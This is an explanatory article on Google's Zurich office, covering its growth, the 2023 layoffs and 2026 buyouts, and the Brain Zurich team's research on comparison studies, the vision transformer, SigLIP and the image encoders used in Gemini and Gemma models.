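# Google and Google DeepMind in Zurich: from the Brain team to Gemini

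## The Zurich office and its Brain team: company records and press reports

Google's Zurich office is one of the company's largest engineering sites outside the United States. It opened in 2004 and now has about 5,000 staff, many of whom work on products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Since 2016 it has also had a machine-learning research group, which included a team from Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research divisions. That fairly small team, Brain Zurich, did much of the work on the vision transformer, an image-recognition design that many later AI systems build on. In 2023 the team became part of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, and some of its researchers have since left for competitors.

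The size of Zurich's role is harder to establish. Company statements and press reports are a decent guide to the office's size and history, but their headcounts cover the whole site or the whole country, never the research team alone.

### From two employees to 5,000

Google's first employee in Zurich was Tom Hanan, a sales manager who worked from home at the start of 2004, according to Swissinfo's *"Zoogler" revolution gains momentum* (2008). An engineer soon joined him in a small office. Urs Hölzle, Google's vice-president of engineering and a graduate of ETH Zurich, the city's federal institute of technology, had the idea for a Zurich site. Google wanted engineers who had no plans to live in California.

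Google's Zurich office grew quickly. Eric Tholomé, one of its three directors, recalled in Worldcrunch's *At the Zurich HQ* that it had 100 employees in 2007. It had 1,300 by the time he spoke. Swissinfo reported more than 400 in October 2008, twice as many as a year earlier. In the winter of 2016–17, Google's *Zurich calling* gave a figure of over 2,000 people from 75 countries, as the company opened new offices beside the main railway station and made room for 5,000.

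The 2019 figure of 4,000 comes from a weaker source, an item by Greater Zurich Area, an agency that works to attract companies to the region. The item was based largely on the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger. The figure is still consistent with the office's growth. When Google completed its campus by the station, its European president, Matt Brittin, wrote of "the 5,000 Googlers" in Switzerland, in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *The New Google Europaallee Campus In Zurich*. In September 2023, Fortune reported more than 5,000 in the city.

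Growth then stopped or nearly stopped. In November 2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that put the Swiss workforce at about 5,000. Some of these counts are for Zurich and others for all of Switzerland, and reporters tend to treat the two as the same, so a difference of a few hundred is not meaningful.

The Zurich office's work has changed less than its size. In 2008 its engineers were building maps and the flight simulator in Google Earth. By 2017 they were also working on Search, Calendar, YouTube and Gmail. Two of their projects are more relevant to the office's later work because both involved getting software to handle language and meaning. One was the engine behind the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The other was the conversation engine for the Google Assistant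 in Allo, a messaging app.

### The job cuts of 2023 and the buyouts of 2026

In January 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce. US staff learned immediately who would lose their jobs, but Swiss law requires employers to consult employees first, so staff in Zurich had to wait. About 250 of them walked out on 15 February, according to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of Google Staff in Zurich Stage Walkout Over Job Cuts* (2023). They wanted talks about alternatives to the cuts, a promise of no further cuts, and support for foreign colleagues whose right to live in Switzerland depended on their jobs.

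Google announced the Zurich layoffs on 14 March, and staff walked out again the next day, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI sends solidarity to Google Zurich workers walking out against unnecessary layoffs* (2023). Swissinfo's *Swiss Google workers stage walkout as job cuts hit Europe* reports that more than 200 people lost their jobs and up to 500 joined the protest. The layoffs affected a little over 4% of the office, a smaller share than Alphabet was cutting worldwide.

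A representative of the trade union Syndicom told reporters that more than 2,000 employees would accept lower pay and shorter hours if Google kept everyone. The union's own statement, *Google Zurich*, says 2,500 were willing to work shorter hours and doesn't mention pay. Both figures are roughly half the office. Google refused the offer and said the cuts kept its roles in line with its highest priorities. Neither the union nor the press broke the layoffs down by team, so their accounts don't show whether Brain Zurich lost staff.

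In June 2026 Google offered Swiss staff who chose to leave one month's pay for each year of service, up to a year's salary. Stanciuc relates that three people familiar with the offer told Reuters it covered several divisions but not DeepMind. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many accepted, though at least four did in one team of roughly 50. IT Reseller's *Google weitet freiwilliges Abfindungsprogramm auch auf die Schweiz aus* (2026) links the programme to the cost of the AI boom, which Google has to offset by saving elsewhere. If that is right, the AI researchers in Zurich benefited from spending that Google offset partly by offering buyouts to some of their colleagues in the same city.

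### "The largest engineering site outside the US"

People who write about the Zurich office nearly always call it Google's largest engineering site outside the United States. Swissinfo was already using this description in 2008, when the office had 400 people. Emmanuel Mogenet, the head of the new research group, used it in June 2016 in *Announcing Google Research, Europe*, and Google repeated it the following winter. At about the same time, Swissinfo's *Google expands in Zurich but tax structure remains unclear* ranked Zurich third among the company's engineering centres worldwide. Worldcrunch had earlier identified the two ahead of it as the headquarters in Mountain View, California, and the New York office.

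There has been little support for the claim since then. In November 2026 Stanciuc wrote only of "a large engineering hub", and Google had been building elsewhere in the intervening decade.

Hyderabad, in southern India, is the most awkward case for Zurich. Google employed about 7,000 people there in May 2022, according to CoreNet Global's *Google Building Its Second Largest Campus In India* (2022), a second-hand summary of a Business Insider story. That is more than any published count for Zurich. The company was also starting on a building of three million square feet in the city, its largest campus outside its headquarters according to The Free Press Journal's *Google begins work on Hyderabad campus, largest outside its headquarters*. In Bengaluru, Google opened a campus in February 2025 that Rangarajan and Rao (2025), in *Welcome to Ananta, Google India's new campus in Bengaluru*, called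 "one of Google's largest offices globally". NDTV reported that it could hold over 5,000 people and that Google had around 10,000 employees in all of India. (If 7,000 of those were in Hyderabad, only 3,000 were left for Bengaluru and everywhere else, so at least one of these numbers is probably loose.)

London is the other rival. Google had 7,422 staff in the United Kingdom at the end of 2023, according to company accounts cited in UKTN's *Google hires 400 more UK staff* (2024). That figure includes staff outside London and in jobs other than engineering. But the London offices are also engineering sites, and they are growing. On 24 November 2026 Google announced plans to buy another building there (Alessi, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*, 2026). The London sites are to house thousands of people working on Gemini, Search and YouTube, according to Yicai's *谷歌拟收购伦敦国王十字区办公楼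 扩建英国AI研发中心* (2026).

A count of engineers by city would settle the matter, but none of these figures separates engineers from sales and support staff. Google has more than 6,000 full-time employees in Ireland, according to its head of Irish operations, Hartley, in *Growing the economy and opening new doors in Ireland*. That is more than it has in Switzerland, but Dublin is the European headquarters, and Zurich's title concerns engineers, not total staff. The title was probably accurate up to 2017. Today it is unproven, and Hyderabad may have overtaken Zurich, so the evidence supports calling Zurich "one of the largest".

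### Google Research, Europe

On 16 June 2016 Mogenet announced "a dedicated Machine Learning research group in Europe", based in the Zurich office. Its members would do research and develop products. They would improve the software infrastructure that other machine-learning researchers use, and work with the linguists already in the building on natural language understanding, or getting computers to understand ordinary speech and writing. Mogenet cited Europe's technical universities as a reason for the location.

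Google's early accounts described the group's subject as speech recognition and reproduction, for use in the Assistant, Photos and Translate. Swissinfo called the group Google's first AI research laboratory outside the United States, which is true only if one excludes DeepMind, the London company Google had bought in 2014.

Olivier Bousquet, who led Brain Zurich, came from the product side of the same office. Bousquet earned a doctorate in machine learning at the École Polytechnique in France in 2002, then worked at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a program needs before its conclusions are reliable. After a period at a start-up that predicted manufacturing quality, Bousquet joined Google Zurich in 2007 and led an engineering team working on language understanding and the Knowledge Graph for Google's search engine. Bousquet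 moved to research in 2016, according to an undated Google Research staff profile, *Olivier Bousquet*, which describes Bousquet as leading the Brain teams in Zurich and Paris.

Sylvain Gelly was one of Bousquet's closest collaborators and co-wrote at least eight of the papers in that profile. Before joining Google, Gelly had co-developed MoGo, one of the first strong computer programs for the board game Go. MoGo chose its moves by playing out many continuations of a position, partly at random, and focusing more on the moves that had done well so far. Olivier Teytaud, who also worked on MoGo, wrote two papers with Gelly and Bousquet on the related problem of choosing which of many possible training runs should get computing time.

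### What the team set out to study

An undated Google Brain slide lists three lines of research for Zurich: optimization for deep learning, representation learning, and "understanding deep learning". For Brain worldwide, it also lists robotics, health, fairness and privacy. Image recognition, for which Brain Zurich became known, does not appear under that name among the Zurich topics.

Optimization here meant finding good settings or a good design for a neural network with as little human trial and error as possible. The papers with Teytaud are part of this work. In one, the researchers started many training runs in parallel and stopped the unpromising ones early, with a statistical guarantee on the choice.

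Representation learning turns raw data into a form that makes later tasks easier, preferably without people having to label everything by hand. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues studied when unlabelled data helps. In their baseline case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*l*, where *l* is the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. They constructed toy examples to show that unlabelled data can improve this rate, and under what conditions. In some, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*l*, so twice as many labels are enough to halve it. In others, it shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*cl*), so a fixed number of extra labels halves it each time. The team also worked on generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data. Its Wasserstein auto-encoder, for instance, compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, while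 a penalty in training pushes the codes towards a simple known distribution. A new code drawn from that distribution can then be turned into a new image.

ETH Zurich has supplied the office with people throughout its history, and this has been its main role there. Hölzle studied at ETH, and in 2019 he told Tages-Anzeiger that the institute had helped Google find expertise quickly, according to Greater Zurich Area. In *Zurich calling*, Google also described research partnerships with ETH and its sister institute in Lausanne, EPFL, on machine learning, machine perception and computer systems. Those partnerships were with Google as a whole, and the announcement did not link them to Brain Zurich or to any particular project.

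The team's experiments rely on pre-training, transfer, convolutional networks and transformers. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers bit by bit until the outputs are right on example data. *Pre-training* is a long first round of training on a big general collection, such as millions of photographs. *Transfer* means adapting the pre-trained network to a new task, usually with far fewer examples, because the network does not start from nothing. A *convolutional network* is a design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter for edges works equally well anywhere in it. Later layers combine these local results into larger shapes. A *transformer*, a design that came from work on text, is not built to favour neighbouring elements. It uses a calculation called attention, which lets every element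 of a sequence draw on every other, and the network has to learn from data which ones matter.

A paper on Bousquet's list describes an unexpected case of transfer between tasks. The researchers pre-trained networks on images with completely random labels, then trained them further on different images. The networks often learned the second task faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers had allowed for simple effects such as the overall size of the network's parameters. Their explanation is that training aligns a network's parameters with the main directions in which the images vary, whatever the labels are. The later layers specialise in the random labels, which can cancel or hide the benefit.

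## Controlled experiments: comparison studies and the vision transformer

Several of the team's early papers compared methods that other people had published rather than introducing new ones. The researchers gave each method the same network, data and amount of tuning, and often found that the differences between them did not hold up. The same concern with fair comparison led the team towards the vision transformer (ViT), and later led other researchers to re-examine ViT.

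### Image generators and disentangled representations

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other tries to tell those images from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, most of which differed in the formula that scores the two networks. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them on four standard image collections. For each variant and collection, they tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how far each step changes the network. They then retrained the best version 50 times from different random starting values.

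Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate image-recognition network turns real and generated images into vectors, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two groups:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Lower scores are better, and no variant had the best score on every collection. One called WGAN-GP had the best score on photographs of faces, 30.0, and the worst of the seven on handwritten digits, 20.3, where two others scored below 7. A weak variant could also beat a strong one if it was tuned more. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning. This overstates the similarity on faces, where the best scores ranged from 30.0 to 65.6. The results better support their narrower conclusion that there was no evidence that any variant consistently beats one of the original GAN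 formulas. They used a single network design and small images, and they warned that the gaps might widen on harder data. The FID also doesn't penalize copying, so a program that stored its training images would get a perfect score.

The paper's byline gives only "Google Brain", with no city. But Bousquet and Gelly are among the five authors, and four of the five signed a 2019 paper as "Brain Team, Zürich", so this was probably Zurich work. Much of the same group followed it with *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), which examined the tricks researchers use to keep GAN training stable.

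*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) was the next large comparison, and it has a stronger link to Zurich. It came from ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google Brain, and Locatello did part of the work at Google's Zurich office. The paper is a concrete example of the collaboration with ETH that Google's announcements described only in general terms.

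A disentangled representation stores each factor behind an image, such as an object's colour or position, in its own number, so changing one factor changes only one number. Locatello and colleagues proved that a program can't find such a representation from unlabelled images alone, as many researchers had hoped it could; it also needs built-in assumptions. Suppose independent factors *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), with *d* > 1, generate the images. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, although every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z*. In the simplest case, two independent, normally distributed factors with equal spread form a round cloud when plotted as points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new coordinate mixes both old ones. A program given only the images can't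 determine which coordinates are the true ones.

Real images might still have some structure that existing methods exploit, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random starting values, on seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. Settings that had worked on one data set and measure did at least as well as a random pick only 54.9% of the time on another data set and measure, which is only slightly better than chance. The researchers also did not find that higher scores reliably reduced the number of labelled examples a later task needs, though they cautioned that none of their models reliably disentangled the factors.

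### The test suite and the baseline

A representation is supposed to make later tasks easier, so the direct test is to try it on them. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test suite for this, called VTAB. It has 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight test understanding of a scene's structure, for example by counting objects or estimating the distance to the nearest car. The rules forbid pre-training on the test tasks, even on their unlabelled images.

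The team ran 18 methods through the suite with near-identical networks. One method used no pre-training and averaged 42.1%. The rest started from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Pre-training with all of ImageNet's labels raised the average to 65.6%. A network that had only a tenth of the labels, but was also trained to recognise how far the researchers had rotated an image, averaged 64.8%. The auto-encoders, including the team's own Wasserstein auto-encoder, did worse than no pre-training.

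A model's overall VTAB score is its average over 19 tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports VTAB scores for 32 models and shows that their ranking changes depending on which group of tasks is counted, so small differences in the overall score mean little.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), also from Zurich, then tested how far pre-training could go with a standard convolutional network, the ResNet, simply by making everything larger. The team pre-trained on ImageNet, on the larger public set ImageNet-21k (14 million images), and on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images. Roughly 20% of JFT's automatically generated labels are noisy. The largest network had 928 million parameters.

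Much of the paper is about keeping the recipe simple. The team replaced batch normalization, a common step that rescales a network's internal values using averages over many images, because it hindered transfer. For fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the network to a new task, they used a fixed rule based on the number of examples: 500 training steps for tasks with fewer than 20,000, 10,000 steps for those with fewer than 500,000, and 20,000 steps for anything larger. The version trained on JFT, BiT-L, reached 87.54% on ImageNet and 76.3% on VTAB, where the previous best was 70.5%. With five labelled examples per category, it reached 72.0% on ImageNet. Kolesnikov and colleagues also found that increasing only the data or only the network size could make results worse, and that the two had to grow together.

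### How the vision transformer works

BiT showed what a convolutional network could do with 300 million images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used the same data to find out whether an image model needs convolution at all. They took the standard transformer and changed as little as possible. A colour image of 224×224 pixels passes through it as follows:

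1. The model cuts the image into square patches. An image of height *H* and width *W*, with patches *P* pixels wide, gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches. Here that is 224 × 224 / 16² = 196, in a grid of 14 by 14.
2. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers. A patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, so the list has 768 entries. Multiplying it by a learned matrix **E** gives a vector of length *D*, the size the network uses throughout. *D* is 768 in the smallest version and 1,280 in the largest.
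3. It puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the others. The token belongs to no patch, and its job is to collect information about the whole image. The sequence now has 197 vectors.
4. It adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because attention by itself takes no account of order. The input to the first layer is then **z**₀ = [**x**_class; **x**₁**E**; …; **x**_N**E**] + **E**_pos.
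5. In the attention layers, each vector produces a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The weights softmax(**qk**ᵀ/√*D*_h), where *D*_h is the length of a query, measure how well one vector's query matches every key, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel and then passes every vector separately through a small ordinary network. The smallest version has 12 such layers, the largest 32.
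6. A final classifier reads only the class token and predicts the category.

Patches keep the computation manageable. Attention compares about 38,000 pairs when there are 196 patches, instead of the roughly 2.5 billion it would compare with single pixels.

Every layer of a convolutional network has the two-dimensional layout of an image built in, while ViT has to learn almost all of it from data. After training, the position embeddings of patches in the same row or column were similar, so the model had learned the grid. Some parts of the first layers already used information from most of the image, which the small filters of an early convolutional layer can't do.

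### What the experiments found

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how much data ViT needs to learn the layout of images from scratch. They pre-trained it on the same three collections as BiT and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The table compares the best ViT result for each collection with the one Kolesnikov and colleagues reported for their largest network.

| Pre-training data | Images | ViT | BiT |
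|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 88.55% | 87.54% |

ViT was behind on the smallest set, level on the middle one and ahead on the largest. The sets differ in content as well as size, so the researchers also trained on random subsets of JFT alone, with the same settings throughout. The pattern held, with a small ViT doing much worse than a ResNet that used a similar amount of compute on 9 million images, and better on 90 million or more.

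The result that attracted the most attention was that the largest model, ViT-H/14, outscored BiT-L with about a quarter of the pre-training compute. ViT-H/14 needed 2,500 TPUv3-core-days (days of work by one core of Google's own AI chip), while BiT-L needed 9,900. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that the compute needed depends on training choices as well as architecture. For example, BiT-L's training went through the data 40 times, and ViT-H/14's only 14 times.

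They therefore ran a controlled comparison, in which ViTs and ResNets used the same optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network based on its errors) and trained for either 7 or 14 passes through the data. ViTs needed a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same average accuracy across five data sets. On ImageNet alone, the strongest ResNet reached 87.2% with 3,306 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and a ViT reached 87.1% with 1,567. This reduction of about half is large but well below the headline figure.

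### Berlin, Zurich and Amsterdam

ViT was developed only partly in Zurich. In Google's announcement, *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, Houlsby and Weissenborn (2020) thank "our co-authors in Berlin, Zürich, and Amsterdam", and the paper's acknowledgements list the same cities. Neither document specifies who worked in which city.

Earlier papers help show who worked in Zurich. Five of the twelve ViT authors (Beyer, Gelly, Houlsby, Kolesnikov and Zhai) had co-written the BiT paper from Zurich the year before. All but Gelly are among the six people credited with equal technical contributions to ViT, and Houlsby was also one of its two advisers. The other adviser, Dosovitskiy, co-wrote the VTAB paper, which gives Zurich as its address, but one address for 17 people is weak evidence of where any one of them worked. Zurich also supplied the modified ResNet used as the baseline, parts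 of the fine-tuning procedure, and VTAB. Of the three offices that worked on ViT, Zurich made the largest contribution that can be traced from these papers.

The model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues name as the closest to theirs also came from Switzerland, from EPFL in Lausanne. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) had already cut small images into patches of 2×2 pixels and applied attention to all of them. They also proved that an attention layer can reproduce any convolution if it has enough heads (parallel attention calculations). Each head puts all its weight on one fixed offset, such as "one pixel up and to the left", so nine heads can imitate a 3×3 filter. In their experiments, the heads did form such grids. Their best model matched a small ResNet at 93.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, but used more than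 five times the computation. ViT extended the approach to a larger scale, with larger patches that made normal photographs practical to process and pre-training on hundreds of millions of images.

### Does ViT need so much data?

Within months, researchers at Facebook AI and Sorbonne University trained a ViT well without Google's private data. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture of the smallest ViT and changed the training, mainly by making heavier use of altered copies of each image. Trained on ImageNet alone, their model, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with the 77.9% Dosovitskiy and colleagues had got from the same design at the same resolution. Training took two to three days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

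Distillation, in which a network also learns to copy a teacher network's outputs, raised the best score to 85.2%, above the 84.15% that the same ViT design had reached after pre-training on JFT. But the teacher was a convolutional network. When Touvron and colleagues compared two teachers of almost equal accuracy, the student scored 83.8% with the convolutional teacher and 83.1% with the transformer. They think the student probably picks up some of the convolutional network's built-in assumptions from its outputs. If so, DeiT made up for part of the missing data with assumptions about images that ViT had deliberately left out.

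Later work by Steiner and colleagues supported the same conclusion. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) reports that careful tuning of the training generally let ViT reach the same accuracy with about a tenth of the data. ViT's original weakness on small data sets was therefore partly due to the training recipe used in 2020.

### Does it need attention, and is it better than convolution?

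The next challenge came from *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021), which shares seven of its twelve authors with the ViT paper. Its model uses neither attention nor convolution. It arranges the patches in a table with one row per patch, and alternates between two small networks, one applied to each row and the other to each column. The column network mixes information between patches. After pre-training on JFT, Mixer reached 87.94% on ImageNet, between BiT-L and ViT-H/14, and ran about 2.5 times as fast as ViT-H/14. Trained on ImageNet alone, it scored 76.4%, about three points behind a comparable ViT. With enough data, then, a model could do without attention and lose only a little accuracy.

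Supporters of convolution responded by improving convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional design that competed with the leading vision transformers of its time on several benchmarks.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They objected that many papers had compared ViT with weak convolutional networks, usually the original ResNet. They instead took NFNet, a stronger convolutional network from about the same time as ViT, and pre-trained it on JFT-4B, a set of roughly 4 billion labelled images. Their largest model reached 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with an extra step in fine-tuning. They estimated that a ViT scoring 90.2% would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. They saw "no strong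 evidence" that pre-trained ViTs beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

Their comparison has limitations too. The ViT figures come from other papers that used a slightly different version of JFT, and the researchers had optimized NFNet for the TPU-v4, the chip on which they measured compute. But Beyer, one of ViT's main authors, supplied the speed estimates for the ViT models and commented on a draft, which makes an unfair choice of baseline less likely.

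Recent work mostly supports the view that convolutional networks and ViTs perform about equally well. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that ResNets reach similar accuracy to ViT when trained with modern methods. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports a small controlled test on measuring finger positions in photographs of hands. With the same pre-training, a ConvNeXt explained 40.5% of the variation and a ViT 37.9%. Giving the ConvNeXt more pre-training data added five percentage points, about twice the difference between the designs. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) also finds that pre-training matters more than the choice of design, in this case for microscope images of cells. *ViT-5* (2026), which proposes an updated ViT, treats plain ViTs and ConvNeXt as equals at comparable computing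 budgets.

Accuracy per unit of computation is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer ViT. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that ViT has the practical advantage of letting one model use similar components for images and other data, such as text.

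## From the 2023 merger to Gemini: technical reports, staff pages and job adverts

ViT's suitability for handling images and text in one model became more important in April 2023, when Google moved Brain Zurich into a new laboratory that was to build such models. Evidence of Zurich's contribution is weaker from then on. The team's papers had often listed its city, but Google signs the reports on its large models collectively, so some of the best clues come from researchers' own pages and job adverts.

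### The merger

On 20 April 2023 Google combined Brain with DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described this as the company's latest attempt to keep from falling behind in AI. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, told staff that a single team with Google's computing power would make faster progress. In a separate note, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that he also wanted simpler decision-making.

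Hassabis became head of the new laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu led its research. (Kavukcuoglu took over the whole laboratory in August 2026.) Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the division Brain had left. Dean's first project was to be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", almost certainly the models Google released as Gemini that December.

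Neither note mentions Zurich. Brain Zurich must have moved, because all of Brain did, but it is less clear what happened to the office's other researchers. An undated Google Research page, probably older than the merger, lists five research fields in Zurich: algorithms and optimization, data compression, machine learning, machine perception, and natural language understanding. After the merger, Google Research kept algorithms and theory, along with privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI, so the Zurich algorithms researchers probably stayed. The announcements don't show whether the perception and language groups did.

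Two later transfers probably moved more of them. In April 2024 Pichai announced, in *Building for our AI future*, that all the teams building models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI teams, which had stayed in Google Research a year earlier. Google Research kept computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, also moved to Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected this to get new models into the app faster and make post-training (later training that makes a model follow instructions) more efficient. Both transfers were company-wide, and Pichai again named no offices, but Google DeepMind lists Zurich as one of its ten locations.

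### From the vision transformer to multimodal models

The original ViT could only sort pictures into categories. To answer a question about a picture, a system also needs a language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe the usual way of joining the two, in which developers first train each part separately:

1. An image encoder, often a ViT without its final classifier, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors.
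2. A connector, often a single matrix, converts each vector to the length the language model uses for pieces of text.
3. The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with those for the user's question, so its attention layers can draw on both.
4. Further training on pictures and text teaches the parts to work together. Developers may adjust the whole system at this stage or only the connector.

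Brain Zurich's researchers worked on the encoder. In early 2023 the largest language models had over 100 billion parameters and the largest standard ViT had 4 billion, according to an abstract on Mario Lucic's undated Google Research staff page. Lucic co-wrote the paper on ViT-22B, which had 22 billion. Its results improved with size, even when the researchers left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. ViT-22B was also closer to human vision in how much it relied on objects' shapes rather than their texture.

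The PaLI models combined large ViTs with multilingual language models. The first appeared in 2022, and its many authors included Beyer, Houlsby, Kolesnikov and Zhai, who had all worked on BiT in Zurich. Lucic co-wrote the paper on PaLI-X, a larger successor that set new records on more than 20 benchmarks, in tasks such as captioning and answering questions about documents. PaLI-X could also count objects in complex scenes, although its training had not explicitly included that task.

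### How SigLIP learns from captions

The ViTs in the first PaLI models were trained on photographs labelled with categories. A caption describes more of a picture than a category such as "dog", which leaves out most of it. SigLIP, a 2023 training method whose first author was Zhai, therefore uses images paired with text from the web.

SigLIP trains two networks together. One turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a text, and both vectors have length 1. Their similarity *s* is the dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Earlier methods such as OpenAI's CLIP made the network pick the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch, the group of examples it processes at one time. SigLIP instead treats every combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? The loss, or penalty,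 for one combination is

loss = log(1 + exp(−*z*(*ts* + *b*)))

where *z* is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and the network learns the numbers *t* and *b* along with everything else.

A batch of 1,000 pairs gives 1,000 true combinations and 999,000 false ones. The researchers allowed for this imbalance by starting with *t* = 10 and *b* = −10. An image and text whose vectors are unrelated (*s* = 0) then get a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of belonging together. The loss is close to zero if they are a false pair, but about 10 if they are a true pair, in which case training pulls their vectors towards each other.

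Scoring combinations separately also makes it easier to spread a batch over many chips. CLIP has to compare each score with all the others in the batch, while SigLIP can work through the combinations in blocks and add up the losses.

After training, developers can discard the text network and use the image network as an encoder. The paper on PaLI-3, a smaller PaLI model, directly compared an encoder trained on captions with one trained on categories. The caption-trained encoder, SigLIP, was slightly worse at classifying images but better in a multimodal model, especially at locating objects and reading text in pictures. SigLIP 2 (2025) kept the yes-or-no scoring and added other training tasks, such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of an image.

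PaliGemma (2024) combined these parts in a small model that anyone could download. It used a single matrix to connect a SigLIP encoder of about 400 million parameters to a Gemma language model of about 2 billion. Its main authors included Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, who had also worked on BiT and ViT.

### Which encoders Gemini and Gemma use

The connection to Gemini is looser. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first version, names Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI as inspirations for how the model encodes images. Flamingo came from DeepMind before the merger. The report also cites the ViT paper as earlier work on image understanding. Unlike Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, Gemini was trained on text, images, audio and video from the start, and it can produce images as well as read them. Zurich's earlier research clearly influenced Gemini, but the citations don't show who built Gemini's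 image input or whether it contains a SigLIP encoder.

Google publishes more about Gemma, and Gemma models use different encoders. Gemma 3 (2025) uses SigLIP in the versions that accept images. Gemma 3n, which is designed for phones and other small devices, uses MobileNet-V5, according to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026). MobileNets are mainly convolutional, so Google does not use ViT for every purpose.

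Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models. The two smallest, E2B and E4B, have a ViT encoder with 150 million parameters, and the two largest, 26B and 31B, have one with 550 million. Google DeepMind doesn't name the method it used to train the encoders. The larger encoder has 27 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, the same as the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, which suggests but doesn't prove a common origin.

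These encoders cut an image into patches of 16×16 pixels, as ViT did, and then merge each block of 3×3 patches into one vector for the language model. An image of 672×960 pixels gives 2,520 patches, which are merged into 280 vectors. Users can choose a limit of between 70 and 1,120 vectors per image, depending on how much detail they need.

### A Gemma model without an encoder

The fifth model, Gemma 4 12B, has no separate encoder. Google released it in June 2026 for use on laptops. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says the model omits a separate encoder because the language model would have to wait for it to finish and because it would take up extra memory.

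Gemma 4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48×48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 6,912 numbers. One learned matrix turns the list into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the model adds information about the patch's position, and the vector goes straight into the language model. This module has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the encoder it replaces. The model processes sound in a similar way, in slices of 40 milliseconds.

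Google's claim that the model performs nearly as well as the 26B version holds for images at full resolution but not, according to Google DeepMind's own figures, at lower resolution. InfographicVQA consists of questions about charts and posters. OmniDocBench measures errors in reading documents, so a lower score is better.

| Test | Vectors per image | 26B (large encoder) | 12B (no encoder) | E4B (small encoder) |
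|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfographicVQA | up to 1,120 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 70.0 |
| InfographicVQA | up to 280 | 77.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| OmniDocBench | up to 1,120 | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
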